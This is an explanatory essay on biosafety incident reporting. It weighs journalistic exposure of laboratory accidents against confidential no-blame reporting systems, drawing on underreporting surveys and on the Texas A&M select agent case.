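# Public exposure versus confidential no-blame reporting for learning from laboratory incidents

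## What counts as a laboratory incident and who hears about it

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have accidents, such as a needle going through a glove or a culture splashing across a bench, and usually nobody falls ill. Other laboratories could learn from these accidents, but many never become known outside the room where they happened. One remedy is for outsiders, mostly journalists and watchdog groups, to publish what went wrong and name the institution. A competing remedy is a confidential system, like the one pilots use, that collects reports from workers and punishes nobody for an honest mistake.

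In July 2000 a 35-year-old microbiologist in Alabama went to an emergency department with fever and muscle pain, and died the next day. That December a 52-year-old microbiologist at Michigan's state public health laboratory died a day after falling ill. Both had handled *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis and blood poisoning, and tests could not distinguish the strains that killed them from the strains they had worked with. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then asked members of professional email lists about other cases, according to its report *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcal Disease*. They described 14 from the previous 15 years that had never appeared in any report. Six of those 14 patients died, which, with the two deaths in 2000, makes eight deaths among 16 patients. A later analysis, *Assessing the risk of laboratory-acquired meningococcal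 disease* (2005), gives the same totals.

In *Biological Laboratories* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, mistakenly placed all eight deaths among the 14. It also argued that earlier reports might have saved the two microbiologists. This argument has some merit. In 1991, with two deaths in hospital laboratories to go on, CDC had concluded in *Laboratory-Acquired Meningococcemia* that workers who followed standard practice were probably at no increased risk. More cases might have changed that judgment sooner. But publishing a lesson does not ensure that laboratories act on it. A California microbiologist died of the same disease in 2012, about ten years after CDC had urged laboratories to handle the bacterium inside protective cabinets. Sheets, Harriman and colleagues (2014) found in *Fatal Meningococcal Disease in a Laboratory Worker*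 that the laboratory had still been working with cultures on the bench top. CDC reported that the federal workplace safety regulator issued three serious citations.

People who favor public exposure argue that institutions have reasons to keep accidents quiet. A university that admits an accident risks its funding and its reputation, and the officials who receive the report have little reason to spread it. Outsiders such as journalists don't share these incentives. The Intercept (2022), for example, obtained more than 5,500 pages of documents from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, including 18 years of incident reports that detail hundreds of accidents. On this view, the prospect of such a story makes hiding an accident riskier than admitting it. People who live near a laboratory also have a claim to know what happens in it, whether or not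 the news makes anyone safer.

People who favor no-blame reporting point out that the worker is often the only witness to an incident. If she expects a reprimand, or a headline that her employer will hold against her, she can keep quiet, usually without consequence. Blame also tends to miss the cause. GAO borrows the example of a step that people keep tripping over, where at some point it makes more sense to fix the step than to scold the people. Hospitals that treated medication errors this way found faults in how they labeled and stored drugs. Correcting those faults protected patients from the same errors by any member of staff, including those who had never made them. GAO also observes that institutions hesitate to publish infections for fear of bad publicity and lost funding. Supporters of public exposure can cite this as a reason to require publication, while supporters of no-blame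 reporting can cite it as a warning about the effects of more publicity.

### Why harmless events matter

An incident is an unplanned event in a laboratory that harms someone, exposes someone to a pathogen or breaks containment. A near miss could have done one of these things but did not. Safety specialists picture such events as a pyramid. The wide base consists of hazards, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty piece of equipment, before anything has gone wrong. Near misses are in the middle. Accidents that injure or kill are at the narrow top, including laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through laboratory work. GAO uses "incidents" for the middle layer, while NIH and many universities use the word for actual exposures, so two counts of "incidents" may cover different kinds of events.

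Laboratories can learn most from the lower layers, because the top layer holds so few cases. GAO quotes the complaint that accident data are "too sparse, too late and too statistically unreliable" to manage safety by. The meningitis cases support this complaint. CDC estimated that 9,000 US microbiologists a year handled the bacterium and knew of six infections among them in five years, a rate of 13 per 100,000 a year, against about 0.2 among adults of similar age. But with only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 29, and leaving out the three infections from 2000, the year that prompted the search, lowers the estimate to 7. In 15 of the 16 cases worldwide, the laboratory had not used a protective cabinet, but we can't tell how much a cabinet helps without knowing how many microbiologists worked at an open bench and stayed well. Reports of splashes and shortcuts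 that hurt no one would begin to supply the missing information.

A fatal accident can also leave investigators without their best witness. One of the two people whose deaths CDC described in 1991 had told her husband about a mishap at work about a week before she fell ill. Her laboratory had no report of it and her co-workers recalled nothing, so the investigators never learned what had happened. After a near miss, the worker can still explain it, and GAO expects workers to be less afraid to do so because an event without serious harm is seldom a legal violation.

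The argument works only where minor and serious events share causes, as they plausibly do with needles. Boston University's *NEIDL Incident Report Q4 2020* (2021) includes a research assistant who pricked her finger with a sterile needle while taking it out of its package. No pathogen was involved, but the university traced the event to poor understanding of the procedure, which could have serious consequences if a needle carried a pathogen. Smaller events might not precede a rare failure of a building's ventilation, though. A very low threshold for reporting can also overwhelm a system with trivial reports and persuade workers that it has little value, GAO cautions.

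How much an event matters also depends on the pathogen, for which laboratories use a scale of four biosafety levels. Each level combines work practices, equipment and building design.

| Biosafety level | Suitable for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults |
| 2 | Agents that pose a moderate risk, such as *Neisseria meningitidis* |
| 3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled |
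| 4 | Dangerous and exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening disease |

### From the bench to the regulator

On Saturday, September 24, 2016, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis grazed her hand with a needle in a level 3 laboratory. She had been injecting an antibody into mice infected with chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The Intercept reported that she was alone and that the virus was a recombinant strain, meaning scientists had altered its genetic material. Nobody else knew of the accident until she chose to mention it, and by then she was already sick, according to Hvistendahl (2022), in *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident*.

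After the worker, the principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory, must report the incident. NIH guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material require the investigator to report any significant accident or illness within 30 days to the biosafety officer, the institutional biosafety committee and NIH. Universities may add their own rules. Virginia Tech's *Policy on Incident Reporting* (2012) requires researchers to tell the biosafety officer about a needlestick immediately, and extends the duty to hazardous organisms that have not been genetically engineered. The biosafety officer inspects laboratories and investigates accidents. At this stage, the readers of a report are the laboratory, the safety staff and any doctors they consult.

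The institutional biosafety committee is the first stage at which people outside the institution can learn of an incident. NIH requires the committee to have at least five members, including two who are unaffiliated with the institution and represent the surrounding community. For years, members of the public had to request the committee's minutes. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH told institutions to post the minutes of every meeting from June 1, 2025 onward on a public website, after any allowable redactions. An accident that the committee discusses may therefore appear in the posted minutes, though a reader would have to know where to look.

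The report then goes to NIH. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* calls for immediate reports, rather than reports within 30 days, of overt exposures at biosafety level 2 and of even potential exposures at levels 3 and 4. According to the NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), a puncture with a needle containing recombinant DNA can be reportable, while a minor, properly cleaned spill of low-risk material generally is not. NIH staff check whether the institution responded adequately and may ask for more. The office's description of what it does with a report does not mention passing the lesson to other laboratories.

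A letter in The Intercept's *Chikungunya Lab Infection Report to NIH* (2022) shows that the first report to NIH in the chikungunya case was dated September 30, six days after the accident, and that a second followed on October 13. Washington University later stated that it had investigated with its biosafety committee, followed NIH's recommendations and improved its safety program, and that the student had recovered within days. The public learned of the accident six years after it happened, though no rule had kept the report secret. NIH warns institutions that it may release incident reports in full and tells them to leave out personal details. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but someone has to make the request.

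Separate rules apply when the pathogen is a select agent, meaning it is on a federal list of pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory to notify CDC or the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service as soon as it discovers a theft, a loss, or a release that exposes a worker or escapes the primary barriers. The laboratory must then submit a completed form within seven days. The public has much less access to these notifications, because the U.S. Code forbids the federal agencies involved to disclose them under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress receives an annual summary of their number and nature. Health authorities or the public hear of a particular release only if the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that it threatens health or safety and judges it necessary to tell them.

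The two branches can treat the same event differently. On December 9, 2019, a researcher's breathing hose came loose for a few seconds at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The laboratory told the select agent regulators immediately. University officials consulted infectious disease doctors and decided that the event did not meet NIH's definition of even a potential exposure, so they did not immediately report it to NIH, according to the university's *Dec. 9, 2019*. NIH eventually asked for a report and received it on February 10, 2020. A newspaper reporter portrayed the interval as a delay. The university's *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety* called that portrayal inaccurate and pointed to a series of meetings with NIH during those weeks. In either case, the university was the first to judge whether the event was reportable, and it had an interest in the answer.

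Many laboratories fall outside both branches. According to its reporting template, NIH requires no report if an incident did not involve research subject to its guidelines. A draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would replace those guidelines. If a hospital microbiologist catches meningitis from a patient's sample, the organism is neither recombinant nor a select agent. Her case may reach a state disease registry, but GAO notes that registries generally do not record where an infection came from. *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (Ross and Harper, 2023) reports that many countries require no reporting at all, and that an accident may be recorded only in the laboratory's own ledger. It discusses a review of published reports from 2000 to 2021 that found 309 infected people and 16 escapes of pathogens worldwide, probably a tiny fraction of the true number of infections.

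### What can stay secret

An incident report has at least four parts: the person, the institution, the event and the lesson. Each can be public while the others stay secret, though arguments about openness often treat the report as a single thing to publish or withhold. Boston University's account of the sterile needle names the institution and describes the event, its cause and the remedy, but identifies the worker only as a research assistant. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2020) posted a redacted copy of its report to NIH with the university's name on the form. CDC's report on the deaths of 2000 explained the events and the lesson but called the Alabama hospital "hospital A". It also gave each victim's age, occupation, state and dates of illness, and placed one of them in Michigan's state public health laboratory, so colleagues would have recognized both victims at once.

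Public exposure and confidential reporting conflict mainly over whether to name the institution. Journalists can hold an institution to account without naming the student who made the mistake, and a confidential system can publish lessons without saying where they came from. But neighbors and legislators need the institution's name to know which laboratory to question. Publishing it gives managers a reason to resent the report, and perhaps the person who filed it, whom they can usually identify even when the public cannot.

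Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary, and an industry can use both at once. According to GAO, mandatory reporting suits enforcement and serious harm because a regulator needs to know of every such event. Voluntary reporting suits learning and captures near misses and hazards that no rule could list in full.

They differ also in how they protect the person who reports. No-blame, or non-punitive, reporting means that an honest mistake brings no punishment once someone reports it. That is a promise about consequences, and the remaining protections can exist with or without it:

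- An anonymous report reaches a recipient who does not know who sent it. This gives the sender the most cover, but nobody can call back to ask what the label on the tube looked like.
- A confidential report reaches a recipient who knows the name and does not reveal it. Follow-up questions become possible, and the sender has to trust the recipient and the law that shields the files.
- De-identification removes the names, places and details that would give away the person or the institution before anyone circulates the report. It is hardest in small fields, where the pathogen alone may point to one building.
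- Limited immunity waives a penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation in time. It does not cover deliberate acts, and it does nothing by itself to hide a name.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, is the usual model for combining confidentiality with protection from punishment. A laboratory worker who reports an embarrassing near miss through federal channels must either tell a regulator who can punish or create a record that journalists can request. Select agent notifications are closed to public requests, but they go to regulators who can seek fines of up to $250,000 from an individual and $500,000 from an institution for breaking the rules. Laboratories must also give workers the numbers of government hotlines that take anonymous safety concerns, but these hotlines belong to inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing.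 Incident reports to NIH are open to public requests, and NIH uses them to check compliance.

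## How many incidents go unreported, and why

Manheim's *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices* describes three points at which an incident can fail to reach the people meant to hear of it: nobody notices it, a worker notices it but tells no one, or the institution receives a report and keeps it private. Public exposure and no-blame reporting address different points. A promise not to punish can only persuade workers to report incidents they know about, and a journalist who requests documents can only obtain reports that somebody wrote, so neither approach does much about incidents that nobody notices.

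### Incidents that nobody notices

Some of the best evidence on all three points comes from *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium (2007-2012)* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015), which reports two anonymous online surveys run for the national public health institute. One went to biosafety officers, other safety staff and occupational physicians at 206 institutions, and people at 119 of them answered. The other went to 873 laboratory staff at 26 institutions that worked with pathogens known for infecting workers, and 417 answered. Respondents to the two surveys described 140 infections over five years. After removing duplicates and apparent misunderstandings, the researchers could narrow the total only to between 75 and 94, because anonymous answers did not always show whether two people meant the same case.

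In 60 percent of these infections, nobody knew how the pathogen had entered the body. For bloodborne pathogens, respondents knew the route in about 70 percent of cases, since a needle or scalpel leaves a wound. The route was unknown in 78 percent of cases for airborne pathogens and 95 percent for intestinal ones. Workers cannot report droplets too fine to see, and they and their doctors may not connect a later illness with laboratory work. Willemarck and colleagues warn that a doctor could mistake tularemia, a bacterial disease that laboratory workers sometimes catch, for influenza.

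The same uncertainty can inflate the count. In fewer than half of the cases, respondents had proof that the infection came from the laboratory, so some of these people may have caught it from food or a relative.

Testing might reveal these incidents where better reporting rules would not, because it would detect contamination even if nobody had noticed an accident or admitted to one. The Belgian researchers suggest swabbing centrifuges, cabinet controls and telephone receivers for live organisms.

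### Accidents that workers keep to themselves

The Belgian respondents estimated that workers voluntarily reported 65 percent of the incidents they knew about, leaving 35 percent unreported. Such estimates depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) compares workers' memories with official accident reports at an institute in Rio de Janeiro that breeds laboratory animals for Fiocruz, a Brazilian research foundation. Of the institute's 134 animal handlers, 53 volunteered to fill in a questionnaire about their accidents at work, and 33 of them described a total of 49 accidents. The researchers kept the 29 accidents from 2014 to 2019, the years for which they had official reports.

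The workers said they had reported 18 of the 29 accidents, but the researchers found only 16 in the record. So 11 accidents (38 percent) went unreported by the workers' account, and 13 (45 percent) by the record. The two missing reports may have been lost, or the workers may have misremembered making them.

The record also gave a distorted picture of what goes wrong. Workers described five scratches from the study period, none of which appeared in it. It did include both splashes onto eyes or other mucous membranes and two of the three injuries from contaminated sharps. Of the 45 accidents in the record for the whole institute, 20 were falls or cuts that involved no biological material, and only one was a scratch. Unlike most falls, a scratch from an animal can transmit disease. Lessa and colleagues suggest that falls and deep cuts get recorded because they send workers to a doctor, who starts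 the paperwork, while a colleague can clean a scratch on the spot.

The study is small, relies on volunteers, and counts crushed fingers and blows from horses' heads alongside biological accidents. Participants also had to recall events from up to six years earlier. Workers probably forget minor accidents first, and they are also the least likely to have reported those, so the true share of unreported accidents could be higher than 45 percent.

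Surveys elsewhere give varied figures, partly because their questions differ. In an international survey of 2,400 researchers in all kinds of laboratories, described in The Scientist's *Lab Safety in the Spotlight*, just under half had been injured at work, and around a quarter had suffered an injury that they did not report. In Mogadishu, 82 percent of hospital laboratory staff said that they report accidents, according to *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*. But the question was about usual practice rather than a particular accident, and people tend to answer such questions with what they know they should do.

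Near misses probably go unreported much more often than other incidents, though hardly anyone has measured this. One officer in Manheim's survey guessed that workers at his or her institution report far fewer than 5 percent of near misses, but perhaps more than 95 percent when a select agent is involved. The guess fits the general pattern that workers report what looks serious or what the law plainly requires.

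### Reports that stay inside the institution

Manheim sent his survey in January 2020 to the email list of ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety. Sixty biosafety officers completed it, most of them apparently in the United States. Nearly all said their laboratories require workers to report exposures to at least some pathogens, but 63 percent said the reports do not usually leave the institution. Even among the 41 officers responsible for a level 3 laboratory, only 14 sent reports to a national agency and 12 to a state or local one. Much of this non-reporting is legal. One officer wrote, "We report to whichever entity we MUST." Only two of the 60 knew of a legal duty to report near misses, while 49 described such reporting as internal policy or good practice.

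Manheim estimates a response rate of about 8.7 percent, using the number of people responsible for biosafety in an earlier survey as a rough proxy for the list's membership. The responses could be biased in either direction, because laboratories with lax policies are less likely to have an officer who answers such surveys, but officers with problems to describe may have been keener to answer. Nobody reported on a level 4 laboratory. Seven officers left that question blank, including the only two with more than 100 people working at level 3, and Manheim suspects they did so deliberately. There are so few level 4 sites that even an anonymous answer could have identified one.

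Laboratories do not always report incidents to the authorities, even when the law requires it. Belgian employers must notify the labor ministry of any accident that may have released a biological agent capable of causing serious illness. By the time of the survey, no laboratory had ever done so. Only about 40 percent of the safety staff and physicians had heard of the rule, but ignorance cannot fully explain the silence, because four institutions that knew of the rule had infections and did not report them. The Belgian fund that compensates occupational diseases had recorded two of the 75 to 94 infections. It records only cases that lead to a claim, so it would have missed mild illnesses anyway.

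The two Belgian surveys also show that much information about infections is lost before an institution can decide whether to disclose it. Safety staff and physicians across 119 institutions described 26 infections. Laboratory staff at 26 institutions described 68, and all but one of those institutions had also taken part in the first survey. The people responsible for preventing infections had evidently never heard about many of them.

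In the United States, missing reports should be easiest to find for select agents, because institutions must report every theft, loss or release to regulators. Of the 275 registered institutions that CDC oversaw from 2013 to 2015, 201 reported nothing. The other 74 reported about 341 events, based on the total in Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC deadly pathogen labs could be safer, OIG report finds*. If all 275 had faced the same risk, only about 80 would have had nothing to report by chance. Their risks differed, however, since some run many laboratories and others only store samples. Although the total number of reports had grown over the years, CDC worried that the institutions reporting nothing were hiding events, and it asked its parent department's inspector general to investigate.

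The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018) surveyed 22 institutions, chosen to vary in size and type, and obtained usable answers from 21. Fourteen had reported at least one event since registering. The other seven said they had never had one to report. The report found no evidence of underreporting at any of the 21.

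That finding is weaker than it sounds. To check the seven institutions, the office searched CDC's inspection records from 2013 to 2015 and found no citations for failing to report, but inspectors can only cite an institution for an event they have discovered. The office did not verify the institutions' answers, and because it can fine them for not reporting, any that had failed to report were unlikely to admit it. Still, the seven may well have been telling the truth, since they averaged three laboratories each, compared with nine for those that had reported, and three of the seven did no work above level 2.

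Canada checks for unreported incidents more directly, by having inspectors compare a laboratory's internal incident log with the reports it sent to the government, according to *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*. This can reveal logged incidents that the institution didn't report, but it misses any that workers never logged. The Canadian government has not been able to establish how many incidents go unreported.

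### What reaches the published record

Worldwide counts of laboratory-acquired infections come mostly from published reports, which include an infection only if none of the three losses removes it and somebody writes it up. In *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues found 712 infections in 250 reports covering 2000 to 2024. At least 227 occurred in clinical laboratories, which NIH's reporting rules often don't cover.

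The total averages about 28 infections a year worldwide. The Belgian surveys suggest 15 to 20 a year in Belgium alone. Even counting only the infections that respondents could prove came from work, Belgium would account for about a quarter of the worldwide average. It is much more likely that most infections elsewhere never reach a journal. In Thailand, for example, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories* found no national duty to report such infections and no mechanism for doing so.

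The totals also depend heavily on how reviewers search. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) counted 309 infections for that period. Willemarck and colleagues had also counted 309 in an earlier review of published reports, but for 2000 to 2012. Because infections continued after 2012, the later review must have missed or excluded some of the earlier cases. The newer total of 712 is more than twice as high, although it covers only three more years than the 2023 review. Most of the increase probably comes from a wider search, so a trend in these totals is weak evidence of whether laboratories are becoming safer.

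*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events drawn from journals, government records, books and news stories. They include research accidents, accidents in weapons programs and deliberate attacks. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. Manheim and Lewis write that the great majority of known incidents came to light only in retrospect, often because someone other than the laboratory revealed them. This supports the case for public exposure, but news coverage is selective too. Journalists cover deaths and signs of negligence, and many events that laboratories properly report to the authorities never make the news.

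### Punishment, publicity and inconvenience

Workers and institutions may not report an incident because they fear punishment or bad publicity, or because reporting seems more trouble than it is worth. No-blame reporting addresses the fear of punishment, and keeping names confidential addresses the fear of publicity. Neither will help much if people don't report minor injuries because the form is too long. Four studies break down the reasons for not reporting, but they categorize them differently.

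| Study | Who answered | Punishment | Publicity or reputation | Inconvenience or low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | 49 biosafety officers who saw disincentives for workers | Job loss: 25 | No separate figure (loss of funding: 29; social pressure: 24) | Difficulty of reporting: 25 |
| HHS OIG | 21 institutions registered for select agents | 5 | 4 | Burdensome process: 3 |
| Willemarck and colleagues | Laboratory staff, about unreported incidents | Fear or shame: 29% | No separate figure | Not severe enough: 66% |
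| Lessa and colleagues | 14 animal handlers who had not reported an accident | None named | None named | Minor accident: 8; no protocol: 2; bureaucracy: 1; happens often: 1 |

The two remaining animal handlers at Fiocruz said only that they had not wanted to report, which could conceal any motive.

The 49 officers in Manheim's survey make up 82 percent of those who answered, and an equal share said that workers understand why reporting matters for their own safety. The officers were describing other people's motives, though, and their answers don't distinguish punishment from publicity. A laboratory can lose funding because a funder penalizes it or because a news story embarrasses the funder, and social pressure may come from colleagues without any press coverage. In slightly more specific comments, one officer complained that outsiders judge an incident but "never get the rest of the story,"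 and another said that moving from a punitive to an understanding culture had encouraged reports, but workers still feared for their jobs.

Only the inspector general's study counts fear of punishment and fear for reputation separately, and the two were almost equally common. Of the 21 institutions, eight named some fear of negative consequences, and 11 suggested making the process non-punitive or making sure staff know that it is. One described the prevailing attitude as "guilty first." Another pointed out that laboratories must report an accidental exposure on the same form as a theft, which makes it look like a crime. CDC replied that a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, so some of the fear may come from how the process looks rather than from what regulators do.

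In the study's appendix, HHS OIG found that all four institutions worried about their reputation had reported an event before. Three of the seven institutions that had never reported feared punishment, compared with only two of the 14 that had. Perhaps institutions that report learn that the regulator is milder than they expected and the embarrassment worse, but HHS OIG cautions that the numbers are too small to support such comparisons. The study also covers only the fears of institutions, and a technician deciding whether to mention a torn glove has to worry about a supervisor before any regulator.

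CDC staff had similar worries. In 2014 the agency potentially exposed some employees to anthrax and accidentally shipped a dangerous influenza virus to another laboratory (Scientific American, *Why the CDC Was Blasted over Lab Safety Violations*). A panel of outside experts then examined its laboratories and found that a "significant percentage" of staff feared repercussions for themselves or the agency if they reported incidents, according to the passage quoted in Relias Media's *Panel* (2015). The panel's interviews and surveys also showed that many employees did not understand how the agency responds to accidents. Answers were most negative among people who worked at biosafety levels 3 and 4, where an accident could do the most harm (CDC, *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety*, 2015).

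That wording again combines punishment and publicity, but the panel's interviews about the influenza accident are more informative. Scientists at every stage of that accident worried that they had broken the select agent rules, and none mentioned a similar worry about biosafety, so in this case, at least, they were thinking about the regulator. The panel recommended that staff be able to report without fear of punishment and that the agency treat a failure to report as a breach of responsibility. Government Executive (2016) reported that the panel's follow-up a year later still found fear of retribution, especially among contractors. Few staff had answered the second safety survey, so the extent of this fear is hard to judge.

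Among the Fiocruz workers who had had an accident, 11 of 16 outsourced workers had reported one, compared with eight of 16 permanent employees. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that workers always report less when they have less job security, plausible as that would be for contractors.

When researchers ask officers or institutions what might stop people from reporting, fear is a prominent answer. When they ask workers about actual unreported accidents, workers usually say the accident was too minor. The answers may differ partly because most accidents are minor, while a general question about obstacles brings serious ones to mind. It is also easier to call an accident trivial than to admit fear. Surveys of workers may therefore understate fear, while surveys of officers may overstate its role in everyday accidents. None of these surveys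 tests whether workers who expect a news story report less than those who don't.

Taken at face value, the Belgian figures mean that workers left about a tenth of the incidents they knew of unreported out of fear or shame, and about a fifth because they thought the incident was too minor. A no-blame system that workers fully trusted might therefore recover the first group but miss the second. Workers are not always good judges of what is minor. When Willemarck and colleagues asked staff to describe the riskiest thing they did, only 13 percent mentioned the organism, the activity and the way an infection could spread. To learn about the incidents workers dismiss as minor, a laboratory would have to teach them which small accidents matter and make the report form short enough to fill in for something as minor as a scratch.

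## What outside exposure did at Texas A&M

Public exposure had one of its clearest successes at Texas A&M University. In 2006 a laboratory worker there caught an infection, and three others showed signs of exposure to a different pathogen. The university's biosafety officer knew of both events that April, but the university did not tell the federal regulator until a year later, after an activist had requested its records. Outsiders have exposed other laboratories too, as with the Boston tularemia infections and the USA Today investigations. Texas A&M was especially well suited to this approach because written evidence existed and state law let anyone request it.

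### From the infection to the fine

On February 9, 2006, a tuberculosis researcher helped another Texas A&M laboratory with an experiment on *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock. In people it causes brucellosis, a flu-like illness that can reach the central nervous system. She was there because she knew how to operate the Madison chamber, which the experiment used to infect animals through the air. Afterward she cleaned the chamber as she would have after a tuberculosis experiment. She had a doctorate in microbiology and long experience, but nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*, and her protective glasses did not fit tightly, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

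CDC inspected the university 13 days after the exposure and did not detect it. A congressional subcommittee chairman later criticized the agency for this, but the inspectors had little chance of finding the exposure because nobody yet knew about it. The researcher fell ill more than six weeks after the experiment, and her doctor thought she had the flu. She remembered the *Brucella* experiment only when a specialist found an unknown microorganism in her blood. The state laboratory confirmed the infection on April 16.

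Two weeks earlier, a hospital had called a Texas A&M professor and the biosafety officer to say that three people in the professor's laboratory had tested positive for Q fever, according to The Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever Cluster)*. Q fever is another disease that people can catch from animals. The three had raised antibody levels, which suggest exposure but do not show when or where it happened, and none of them became ill. The bacteria that cause brucellosis and Q fever are both select agents. The university did not report the brucellosis to CDC, though it was required to do so immediately. It also did not report the Q fever results, which CDC later said were subject to the same requirement.

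Texas A&M's interim president, Eddie Davis, testified under oath in October 2007 that the head of the laboratory told the biosafety officer about the brucellosis at once, and that the report went no further because of human error (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets*, 2008). The subcommittee's chairman said the officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who had taken on the job as an extra duty. University officials also said they had believed that only confirmed illnesses had to be reported, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). That might explain why the university did not report Q fever, but not why it did not report the brucellosis, which was a confirmed illness.

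Davis also testified that the county health department had entered the positive *Brucella* test in a database that automatically sent it to CDC. If so, CDC had a record of the case for a year without connecting it to a laboratory.

The activist was Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a nonprofit group in Austin that monitored biodefense research. In *Proliferation of Laboratories Handling Biological Weapons Agents* (2007), Hammond told Congress that the group had filed more than 1,000 requests for records. The group began examining Texas A&M while reviewing laboratories competing to host a planned federal biodefense facility, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007).

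In October 2006 Hammond requested incident reports under the state's public information law. A month later the university produced a document showing one brucellosis incident. It did not identify further documents until April 2007, and it gave them to Hammond at about the time it notified CDC. GAO writes that the group uncovered the lapse "by chance" in unrelated documents, which does not match Davis's account of what Hammond had requested. The request alone did not prompt a report to CDC. The university knew from November that an outsider was asking about the infection, but did not notify the agency for five months. In a statement carried by Scoop, Hammond said the records showed that officials had discussed the duty to report and then chosen to ignore it.

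Once CDC knew, it acted quickly. Its inspectors arrived on April 16, and on April 20 it ordered the university to stop working with *Brucella*, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M*. On April 24 the university reported the Q fever results. GAO writes that the inspectors had found them in clinical records, while Davis testified that the university had found them after the inspectors left. Either way, CDC knew about them two months before Hammond obtained the documents on June 25 and published them. On June 30 CDC suspended all of the university's select agent work, and a spokesman said it had never given a laboratory such a broad order. The new publicity may have hastened the suspension, but by then CDC also had the university's responses to the April inspection.

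The late report of one infection led CDC to discover several other problems. In July a team of 18 investigators found experiments that CDC had not approved, three missing vials of a select agent, and at least seven instances of people having access to such agents without approval. AVMA adds that 17 percent of the staff who had been in laboratories studying Q fever had raised antibody levels.

In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had offered $10,000 the previous September, according to Katsnelson, in *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The fine was larger than the $837,000 total that the health department's inspector general had imposed on ten institutions under the select agent rules by September 2007.

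### What the university and the regulator learned

The university dismissed the person in charge of laboratory safety, according to the subcommittee's chairman. GAO pointed to broader causes, describing a culture of reluctance to be open about problems, both inside the university and with the regulator. It also drew two lessons from the infection. Workers need training on the particular pathogen they handle, even if they are experts on another, and their doctors need to know what they work with. The infected researcher might have received the right treatment weeks earlier if her doctor had known.

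These lessons would be useful to any laboratory, but GAO published them three and a half years after the infection. Hammond found a possible earlier warning from December 2005, two months before the *Brucella* experiment, when three workers at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York tested positive for exposure to tuberculosis after experiments with a Madison chamber. It isn't clear that the two events had the same cause, but a system for sharing incidents could have alerted other users of the device. Hammond pieced the connection together from committee minutes after both had happened.

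Publicity made the university more willing to report for a time, but it could not settle what the university had to report. At first the university reported every raised antibody level in its workers. Then it began to doubt that the exposures had happened on its premises, since one worker had recently come from a clinical laboratory in China where the Q fever bacterium was present. It told CDC that it would count an exposure only once symptoms appeared, and it stopped reporting raised antibody levels without symptoms. CDC considered this a violation.

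CDC officials told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that they planned to change their inspections by interviewing more kinds of workers and reading committee minutes and employees' health records, where inspectors might find unreported incidents. One official, Robbin Weyant, attributed the interest in health records to the agency's experience with Texas A&M and other institutions, so the Sunshine Project had in effect shown CDC where to look.

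### Whether other laboratories began to report

A stronger argument for public exposure is that one institution's disgrace makes others report. Davis told Congress that the episode would "probably cause others to awaken." His successor said the university had proposed such a large fine so that others would know what to expect. But these were predictions, and the university had reason to present its punishment as useful.

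The figures at first seem to support them. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counted 727 reports to CDC from 2004 to 2010, with the annual number rising from 16 to 269. But according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), Henkel, Miller and Weyant, who worked for CDC, thought the increase probably reflected outreach and education, including guidance issued in early 2008. Weyant had directed the program, so they were also judging their own work.

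The guidance cannot explain how the rise began. In October 2007 the Associated Press published a review of confidential reports to the regulators, which Claims Journal ran as *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing*. The review found 36 accidents and lost shipments from January through August 2007, nearly double the number for all of 2004. CDC counted 105 since 2003, so about a third had come in those eight months. The scandal might have prompted some of these reports, but the review does not show how many arrived before April. Some probably came from Texas A&M itself.

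Most of the growth came later. If CDC counted reports in the same way throughout, more than 620 of the 727 were made between October 2007 and the end of 2010, after the first 105. About 460 of those were made in 2009 and 2010, which leaves roughly 160 for the 15 months from October 2007 to December 2008. That is nearly 11 a month, compared with four or five a month earlier in 2007. But the congressional hearing, the new guidance and the $1 million fine all came in the first five of those 15 months, so it is impossible to separate their effects by timing.

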